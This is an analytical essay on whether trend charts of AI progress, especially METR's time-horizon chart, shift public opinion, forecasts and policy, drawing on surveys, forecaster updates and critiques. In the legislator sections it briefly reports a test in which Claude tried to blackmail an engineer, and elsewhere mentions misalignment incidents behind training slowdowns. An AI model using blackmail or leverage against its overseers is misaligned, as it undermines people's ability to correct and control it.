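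The follow-up would test for normalization. Researchers could contact everyone again after two months, and once more after a notable new model comes out, to ask how big an advance the new model is. If the chart works as a reference point, people who saw it should compare the new model with those of 2019, while the others compare it with last season's. Researchers would need a control group to separate the chart's effect from that of the news. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes the kind of shift in opinion that they would otherwise mistake for the chart's effect.

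For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

n = 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which is small but plausible, takes 1,570 people per group. If only a quarter return for the follow-up, the study must start with about 6,300 per group, or nearly 19,000 in all. At the 40 cents Liu and colleagues paid each participant in their lake experiment, paying participants for the first round would cost about $7,500. Follow-ups and longer questionnaires would cost more, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of maintaining the series.

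### Told that AI might take jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060

The best experiment on whether making AI seem closer changes people's views is in Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace many kinds of workers, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The text gave the date as 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group got no date.

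Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for policies including retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

The forecasts had very little effect. People who read one expected automation only slightly sooner, if any sooner. The three groups combined were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their support for the policies didn't detectably change.

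UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news article from Menon's university, is inconsistent about which date worried people most. It first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later says that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The paper's abstract fits the second claim better, since it reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than a claim of imminent disruption.

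The safest reading is that nobody has shown a difference between the dates, so a distant date may not be more alarming. If the groups were about equal, each had roughly 610 people. At that size, if all three forecasts raised worry by the same 0.12 standard deviations, each would have had only slightly better than an even chance of reaching statistical significance, so one could easily pass the test while the other two failed.

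The experiment could also have missed a small effect on policy support. With groups of that size, the researchers were likely to detect a change in support for a policy that half the public favors only if support moved by about 8 percentage points in a single group, or 6 to 7 points with the three groups combined. The null result is good evidence against a large effect, but a chart that moved support by 2 points could still be worth producing.

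Participants also had to take the experts' word for the forecast date, and the experiment did not test how credible they found it. A chart, by contrast, shows past measurements that people can check, which might persuade someone who dismisses predictions. But it might not, because people would still have to believe that the measurements mean something for their own jobs.

### Political speeches in three countries

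Stronger language had larger effects, at least for a few minutes. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most read a three-paragraph speech by an invented politician. The optimistic speech promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. A control group read no speech. These are the differences from the control group, in percentage points:

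| Outcome | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene (64% in control group) | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions concerns about job losses | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition (45% in control group) | −3.0 | −3.5 | no significant change |

The pessimistic speech made people more likely to want intervention but no more willing to sign a petition. About 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only around 3% did. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match the signatures to the speeches people had read.

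A chart would probably have a smaller immediate effect on policy views than these speeches. Each speech ended with promises about what the government would do, and the first question afterwards was whether politicians should intervene, so some participants may have been repeating what they had just read. Participants also had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing, which people scrolling past a chart don't have to do.

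All three speeches, even the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education policies by similar amounts, though some of these results were only marginally significant. The control group had nothing comparable to read, so simply reading about AI policy may have had some effect.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in their policy views. The smaller sample makes it uncertain whether the effect had vanished. If the four groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison with the control group would have had a roughly 77% chance of detecting the original 6.7-point effect, but only about a 27% chance of detecting an effect half that size. Donald Trump had also won the US election and the German government had fallen in the meantime, and these events may have outweighed any lasting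 effect of a speech that people read once.

Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that factual information has longer-lasting effects than this sort of priming, which is encouraging for charts. They also cite an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing people what AI can do, and it suggests putting a short demonstration next to the trend line.

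### Arguments about extinction

The research group AI Impacts tested written arguments about a much larger danger, that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. It ran four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance of such an outcome, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again.

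In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. People's estimates had already been fairly high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11% across the polls.

One of the eleven arguments was a control, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third-worst at raising their estimates. Asking people whether a chart persuaded them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their beliefs before and after they see it.

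An early version of AI Impacts' poll listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. Caveats under a chart might have a similar effect, though the poll was very small. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, probably because, as one reader pointed out, it mentioned an expert estimate of about 5%, which was lower than many participants' own. Those participants may have understood the evidence perfectly well without raising their estimates.

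With about 45 people per argument, the ranking of individual arguments is mostly noise. AI Impacts described the polls as casual and didn't check whether the changes lasted. People also changed their estimates much more often with a slider than with other answer formats, partly because it is hard to select the same number twice.

A live event seems to have moved people more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising some counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

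The change depended on how much people already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern makes sense, because only newcomers hadn't heard the argument before. If it also holds for charts, a chart will change beliefs most among people who have never seen one, and they are also the least likely to look for one.

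The design is weak, though. It had no control group, and only 89 of about 180 attendees completed both surveys. People who choose to attend a talk with that title aren't typical, as their starting estimates show. They may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The answers were ranges, so a move from 59% to 61% counted as a rise of 20 points. Nobody surveyed the audience again later, so the 6-point rise may have been short-lived.

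Dramatic warnings about AI do not seem to crowd out concern about its current problems. The University of Zurich's *How people perceive AI risks* describes three experiments with over 10,000 people in the US and UK, who remained highly concerned about problems such as job loss and discrimination after reading such warnings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that years of prominent warnings had raised public interest in AI regulation. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), short readings did not significantly change AI experts' beliefs.

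### The same view of today, a different view of 2030

Charts might be more useful if people understand present AI well enough but fail to work out where it is heading. Anthropic's surveys of August 2026 seem at first to show exactly that. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the US public with Anthropic's own staff. The surveys by Sacher and colleagues covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, who largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed widely about 2030:

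| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The two rows about people's own work cover only those US adults who have jobs.

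People who agree on AI's present ability can still make very different forecasts if they assume different growth rates. Suppose one person thinks ability grows 1.5-fold a year and another thinks it grows threefold. Over four years, the first expects about 5-fold growth and the second expects 81-fold. A trend chart shows the growth rate, so it could narrow this gap.

But the surveys don't establish that the public extrapolates badly. The last row comes from putting people's answers into Anthropic's economic model, and even the public's 5.4% is about twice the usual growth rate of the US economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, also found that the median member of the public, the median economist and the median AI company employee all expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. Most people seem to expect AI to keep improving, but they disagree about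 how fast it will improve and what will follow.

The two groups may also have different experience of AI today. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% say it cuts the time a suitable task takes by at least three quarters, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Sacher and colleagues think this difference in experience explains the gap better than different theories about the labor market do. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was very similar in both groups.

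Some of the difference in experience is probably real. Many people at an AI company write software, which AI does well, and a nurse may be right to expect it to do less of her work. Staff may also know about models that the public hasn't seen. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and those who work there have a financial interest in believing in it. So the staff's forecasts can't be treated as the correct answers when scoring the public's.

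Distrust could widen the gap too. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 for its Public Record, and Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that only 15% of them trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. People who distrust the companies may dismiss a steep chart as advertising. An experiment could test this by attributing the same chart to different sources, as Brodeur varied message and messenger in a study of AI's environmental impact. It should also measure trust in government, companies and the technology separately, as *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) did.

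People with different values could still disagree about what to do even if they trusted the chart and extended it correctly. Some people who expect AI to transform the economy want to stop it, while others help develop it at Anthropic. Researchers at Caltech found that people who see AI as a replacement for human labor are more likely to support automation taxes and heavy regulation than people who see it as a tool. This suggests that beliefs and policy views are related, but changing people's beliefs in an experiment won't necessarily change their policy views.

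Asking people three questions in order after they see a chart would help to separate these explanations. The first is what the charted quantity will be in 2030. If people get this badly wrong, the problem is extrapolation, and better labels or a doubling time may help. The second is what AI at that level will be able to do. If people extend the line correctly but expect little from such AI, they doubt that the tests mean much outside the laboratory (sometimes with good reason, since METR's tasks differ from ordinary office work). The third is what the government should do. If people accept both the trend and its consequences but don't change their answer to this question, another chart is unlikely to change it.

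### Trials without results

*Anticipating AI* (Fossett et al., 2026), a registered trial of how beliefs about technological progress affect people's decisions about learning, may provide more evidence. Its planned end date was 30 September 2026, and the registry entry lists no results. The trial might include a trend chart, but the entry leaves out the design to keep it from participants.

*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a trial of 1,500 people registered for June 2026, and it also has no results yet. Participants watch a video about technology replacing workers, one about technology making workers more productive, or a control video about the Coase theorem, an economic result on bargaining that is unrelated to AI. The researchers measure participants' stated policy views and whether they sign up for training. An experiment on trend charts could use almost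 the same design, with charts in place of the videos about technology. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) used a similar placebo with 2,000 managers.

A conference paper from April 2026, *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, describes an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about the risk of automation in their own jobs. Its summary gives no results either, but the approach would suit a test of a chart that shows AI progress on tasks from the reader's occupation.

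### How large an effect to expect

A chart maker should plan for a shift of at most a few percentage points in how fast people think AI is improving or how worried they are, and a smaller shift in policy support. The pessimistic speech moved demand for intervention by nearly 7 points, but it argued for intervention, which a chart doesn't do. Menon and Zhang's forecasts, which are closer to a chart in this respect, had no detectable effect on policy support.

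Support for caution may also have little room left to rise. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of Americans said so and about 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. A test that asks only whether people want human control will probably miss any effect the chart has. Asking whether they would accept slower economic growth or a year's delay in new medicines would leave more room for their answers to change.

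The estimate of a few points applies to seeing a chart once. The experiments provide almost no evidence about people who see the same series every few months for ten years, which is how the Keeling curve became familiar. Repetition could strengthen or weaken the effect, so any experiment on a single viewing should afterwards send some participants the updated chart each quarter.

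## Judging whether decision-makers' views move

Officials, company leaders, investors and professional forecasters seldom take part in experiments, so we mostly have to judge a chart's influence on them from what they say and do. The evidence comes in four grades:

1. **Seen:** the chart reached them.
2. **Cited:** they used it in a speech, report or company document.
3. **Credited:** they said it changed their view.
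4. **Acted on:** they decided something differently because of it.

People often cite a chart because it supports something they already wanted to do. Even when they sincerely say it changed their minds, they can be wrong. To show that the chart changed a decision, you need evidence of what they would have done without it, such as a plan they wrote before seeing it.

METR's time-horizon chart is the best AI series for testing whether decision-makers' views move, because so many people refer to it. There is plenty of evidence that decision-makers have seen and cited it, some that it changed forecasts, and almost none that it changed a policy.

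### From a technical paper to official reports

METR published its time-horizon chart in March 2025. A month later, Center for AI Policy's *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI* called the results striking and recommended the time horizon as an intuitive way to understand the risks. In a later explainer for policymakers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox wrote that an overworked official with time for only one indicator should arguably follow this one. Both show that people wanted officials to see the chart, which is weaker evidence that their views moved than officials using it would be.

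Some officials have almost certainly seen METR's chart, since METR is a partner of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and gives technical help to the European AI Office. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI applied METR's method to its own cybersecurity tasks. The length of tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months or faster.

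AISI would probably not have measured cyber skills this way without METR, so this counts as acting on METR's work. But the change was to how a government body measures AI, and AISI's report doesn't show that any decision about AI changed as a result. AISI also tells readers not to treat it as a forecast.

The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for governments, also cites the trend. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the 2026 edition gives a doubling time of seven months and suggests that AI could complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027. METR had already estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks lasting nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. Unless the report meant a higher success rate, its forecast had come true before it was published.

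Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the report, explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they began publishing updates between editions because one report a year was too slow. This is a real change in practice, but they attribute it to the pace of AI in general, so it isn't evidence that METR's chart in particular influenced them.

Company documents are harder to judge. OpenAI's November 2026 figures on its own agents sort research tasks by how long they would take a person, much as METR does. METR probably helped popularize this measure, but OpenAI could have chosen it independently. The training slowdowns that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 are much bigger decisions, and Cotra says they followed a wave of misalignment incidents.

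### What legislators talk about

In June 2025 a US House committee hearing on competition with China turned into an unusually serious discussion of advanced AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes an account that the senior Democrat opened with a clip from *The Matrix*. A Republican asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that another member proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit extreme uses of AI.

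The House of Lords debated advanced AI on 8 and 29 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). None of the first 13 speakers across the two debates mentioned a trend chart. Eight cited well-known AI scientists or company heads, and two brought up the blackmail test, a story that is much easier to retell in a four-minute speech than a growth rate.

One of those speeches shows why a trend series might have helped. Lord Tarassenko said that general-purpose AI was still only at level 1 on a Google DeepMind scale that runs from level 1, comparable to an unskilled person, to level 5, better than everyone. A Google DeepMind paper had given it that rating in November 2023. He may have looked at newer models and reached the same conclusion. But on the day he spoke, METR published revised figures in which the best model's time horizon was about 90 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

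The clearest reference to a trend came from a minister, Baroness Lloyd. According to Hansard, she told the Lords on 26 January that AISI had seen AI's abilities rise steeply over the previous 18 months and was almost sure they would keep growing. She was describing what the institute was already studying, so she cited the trend, but there is no sign that it changed a decision.

The chart may influence legislators indirectly, through scientists and company heads who follow it. Legislators also depend on whoever briefs them. The peers who opened the two debates both thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support, and a chart maker who wants to reach legislators should probably start with such groups. A chart also needs to be relevant to a decision legislators can make. The EU and California have written AI measurements into law, but those are thresholds for training compute.

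### Forecasters who changed their dates

Forecasters provide better evidence because they publish dated numbers. Here are some changes from the period in which METR's trend appeared to speed up:

| Forecaster | Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | Longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours (January 2026) | over 100 hours (March 2026) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | When AI can replace a leading AI company's programmers | late 2029 | mid-2028 (early 2026) |
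| Eli Lifland | The same | early 2032 | mid-2030 (early 2026) |
| Panel of experts | AI's impact by 2040, on a 10-level scale | 7.86 (summer 2025) | 8.06 (spring 2026) |
| Panel of superforecasters | The same | 7.50 (summer 2025) | 7.89 (spring 2026) |

Cotra based her January forecast on METR's trend and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. She abandoned that forecast seven weeks later, mainly because of METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasts are public and concern the same quantity, so this is strong evidence that new trend data changed someone's mind. It is weaker evidence that such data would sway outsiders, because Cotra works at METR. She also had other reasons for the change, such as agents writing a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

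Her correction may have gone too far. If the working week in METR's November results means 40 hours, the best models are at the upper end of her January range and well short of 100 hours. However, METR changed its tasks, which may have lowered the figure.

Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. The forecast displays METR's data, but its authors say METR's chart didn't inspire it, because they had formed their views and mostly finished writing before METR published the chart.

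The chart did influence their later forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists METR's new task set and newly measured models among the reasons for the earlier dates in the table. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also decided that an 80% horizon of one working year would be enough to replace the programmers, down from three.

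To see how much each change matters, start from a horizon of one hour and count 2,000 working hours in a year. Three years is then 12.6 doublings away and one year is 11:

| Assumption | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Three-year horizon, doubling every 5.5 months | 69 months |
| Three-year horizon, doubling every 4 months | 50 months |
| One-year horizon, doubling every 4 months | 44 months |

The faster doubling moves the forecast date 19 months earlier, and the lower requirement moves it another six. The group's own model gives earlier dates because it allows growth to speed up. Some of the faster doubling came from METR replacing tasks, so the forecast moved partly because the test changed and partly because the AI models did. The group has since given more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because it is unclear what time horizon AI would need to replace them.

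### Why many experts still give distant dates

The panel in the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defining it as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests, said 2047.

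It would be easy to conclude that these people hadn't seen METR's chart or didn't believe it, but the same survey asked about it directly. The longest 80% time horizon when the survey began, on 20 April, was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies this doubling time:

255 days / log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 216 days

METR's original estimate of the doubling time was 212 days. The experts' median forecast almost exactly matched an extension of that trend, whether or not they calculated it. Extending the faster trend since 2023, which has a doubling time of 131 days, would have given nearly six hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, a level the experts had expected to take most of the year to reach.

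Their longer forecasts were more cautious. At the original pace, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Experts seem to have expected the trend to hold for a few months and then slow. They may also have doubted that agents would do as well on longer tasks.

Predicting when general intelligence will arrive requires a further judgment, because METR's tasks are mostly software and the definition covers every desk job. Someone can accept the whole chart and still expect lawyers or teachers to outperform AI for decades. According to Epoch AI, a crucial disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, is how much benchmarks reveal about human-level AI. Another data point therefore won't necessarily bring their views closer.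 METR's own staff also disagree. When the New York Times asked them for the chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would begin in 2026, their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%, as The Star reports.

A chart also shouldn't change the mind of someone who expected the new point. If H is a belief about the future and E is the new result, Bayes' rule sets a limit:

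P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a forecaster gives general intelligence by 2030 a 10% chance and is 90% sure that the trend will continue for another year. If it does, the estimate can rise to at most about 11%. A forecaster who also started at 10% but gave the trend only a 20% chance of continuing could go as high as 50%. Judging whether a chart influences forecasters therefore requires knowing what they expected before the update.

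In a pilot study by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters said they would learn little from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, since many already expected it by 2027. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, their median estimates of the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of AI's effective computing power would be 20.5% and 18%, respectively. This suggests telling forecasters about surprising results rather than every new data point.

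Repeated surprises in the same direction should make forecasters question their assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found in late 2025 that benchmark results were outpacing most of the panel's near-term expectations. From summer 2025 to spring 2026, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact rose by only 0.2 levels. The small change could reflect stubbornness, or a reasonable belief that benchmark scores are weak evidence about the economy in 2040.

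### A warning to some and an investment case to others

In January 2026, the leading venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published *2026*, an essay that cited METR and called the performance of agents the one exponential curve to bet on. The essay assumed that the length of tasks agents can complete would keep doubling every seven months, reaching a century of human work by 2037. That would take about 19 doublings from the 30 minutes Sequoia gives for agents at the time. METR's whole record then covered 13 doublings, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about five hours.

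Sequoia cited the chart, but the firm was already enthusiastic about AI and had published a similar essay the year before. To show that the chart changed its investments, someone would need to find a deal it would otherwise have turned down.

The New York Times story goes further, describing companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips in the hope of keeping the METR chart's line going up. The story also suggests that it is only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the world's stock market. This seems to greatly overstate the chart's influence, because frontier training compute had been growing fivefold a year since 2020, five years before the chart existed, and investors can also look at what customers pay. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* presents the chart as the second of seven exhibits, after AI companies'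 revenue.

The claim about markets is at least testable. METR's log gives 15 dates from March 2025 to May 2026 on which it added models, often weeks after their release. A researcher could check whether AI shares moved more than the rest of the market on those days. If such a share's return, relative to the market, typically varies by 2% a day, the average over 15 days has a standard error of:

2% / √15 ≈ 0.5%

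The test would therefore be likely to detect an average effect only if it were about 1.5% or larger. Detecting smaller effects would take more dates, or prices from the minutes after each announcement.

METR staff member Joel Becker says in a Sky News story carried by Coast FM, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), that he has stopped paying into a pension since understanding the trend in AI. That decision is stronger evidence of belief than a quotation in a report, though he had plenty of information besides the chart.

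Some people in AI safety worry that the chart does more to speed up AI development than to make AI safer. Investors can act on it immediately, whereas legislatures may take years, and companies can treat the trend as a target. This worry is plausible, and evidence that investors cite the chart supports it. But investors had other good reasons to invest in AI, while governments have few other public measures of how quickly agents are improving. Withholding the chart would probably leave governments worse informed without slowing companies much.

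### Critics and METR's replies

Critics disagree about whether METR's chart is bad or people read too much into it. In a widely shared critique from January 2026, the researcher Nathan Witkin called METR's evaluation "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". *MIT Technology Review* called the chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. *How to game the METR plot* praises the idea but objects that "14 prompts ruled AI discourse in 2025". It adds that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a company could raise its score, perhaps unintentionally, by training on similar problems.

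METR accepts much of this. Its progress report for December to February recommended the *MIT Technology Review* article as particularly nuanced, and Becker told Sky News that METR was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements. But METR defends the exponential trend. It replies to critics who expect an S-shaped curve that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that when a curve is fitted to early data alone, small differences can put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

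These replies are mostly reasonable, but they reach fewer people than the chart does. Sequoia's essay refers to agents that can "work reliably for ~30 minutes", which sounds like an agent's running time, but METR measures the time a person would need for the task. METR published a page explaining the difference on 6 February 2026, nearly 11 months after the chart. Warnings for decision-makers should therefore be on the image itself, as should any breaks in the series.

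### Experiments on officials

No published experiment appears to have shown officials an AI trend chart and measured what they believed or did afterwards. The closest evidence comes from the 2015 climate talks in Paris. In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) asked negotiators and other policymakers how much the world would warm by 2100, showed them climate models' forecasts and asked again. The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own prior beliefs. European business students started from similar beliefs but moved closer to the forecasts.

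Policymakers changed their views more when they saw each climate model's estimate as well as the overall range, but the format made no difference to students. This is a good reason to test charts on the officials who will use them, since results from students or the public may not apply to them. The finding also supports plotting each AI model as a separate point. The policymakers weren't necessarily wrong to change their views so little, since many had followed climate science for years.

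Error bars may help officials less than researchers hope. In *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) found that policymakers, development workers and researchers responded more to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to confidence intervals. An official who did the same would focus on METR's first time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours, and give too little weight to the interval of 6 to 98 hours.

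COVID-19 shows how hard it is to prove that a graph changed a policy. On 16 March 2020, Imperial College London published projections in which demand for intensive care in Britain exceeded the available beds many times over. The government tightened its advice that day and ordered a lockdown a week later. People often credit the projections, but ministers had also seen what was happening in Italian hospitals and had advice from other modelers. A public inquiry later used minutes, messages and witnesses to reconstruct the decisions. The Imperial graph did have one advantage over METR's, because it included a line for the number of beds and officials could see where demand would exceed it.

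Evidence can change what officials do when it points to a specific action. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. The mayors' towns became 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. The letters were cheap and benefited the town, so using them was a much easier choice than regulating an AI company.

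In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy and found that stories engaged them about as well as expert information. The study measured engagement with the emails, not votes or beliefs. A similar experiment could test AI charts by sending half the legislators METR's chart with a specific proposal, such as independent testing, and the other half the same proposal without the chart. It could then count how many in each group support a bill on the subject during the next year.

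If 10% of legislators would do so anyway, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13% would require about this many in each group:

n = 15.7 × 0.102 / 0.03² ≈ 1,800

Here 0.102 is the average variance of the yes-or-no outcome in the two groups. The required sample size is feasible with the roughly 7,400 US state legislators, but not with the 650 members of the House of Commons. For a single parliament or ministry, it would be more practical to record officials' forecasts and plans before a briefing, ask again a few months later, and check whether budgets or testing requirements had changed.
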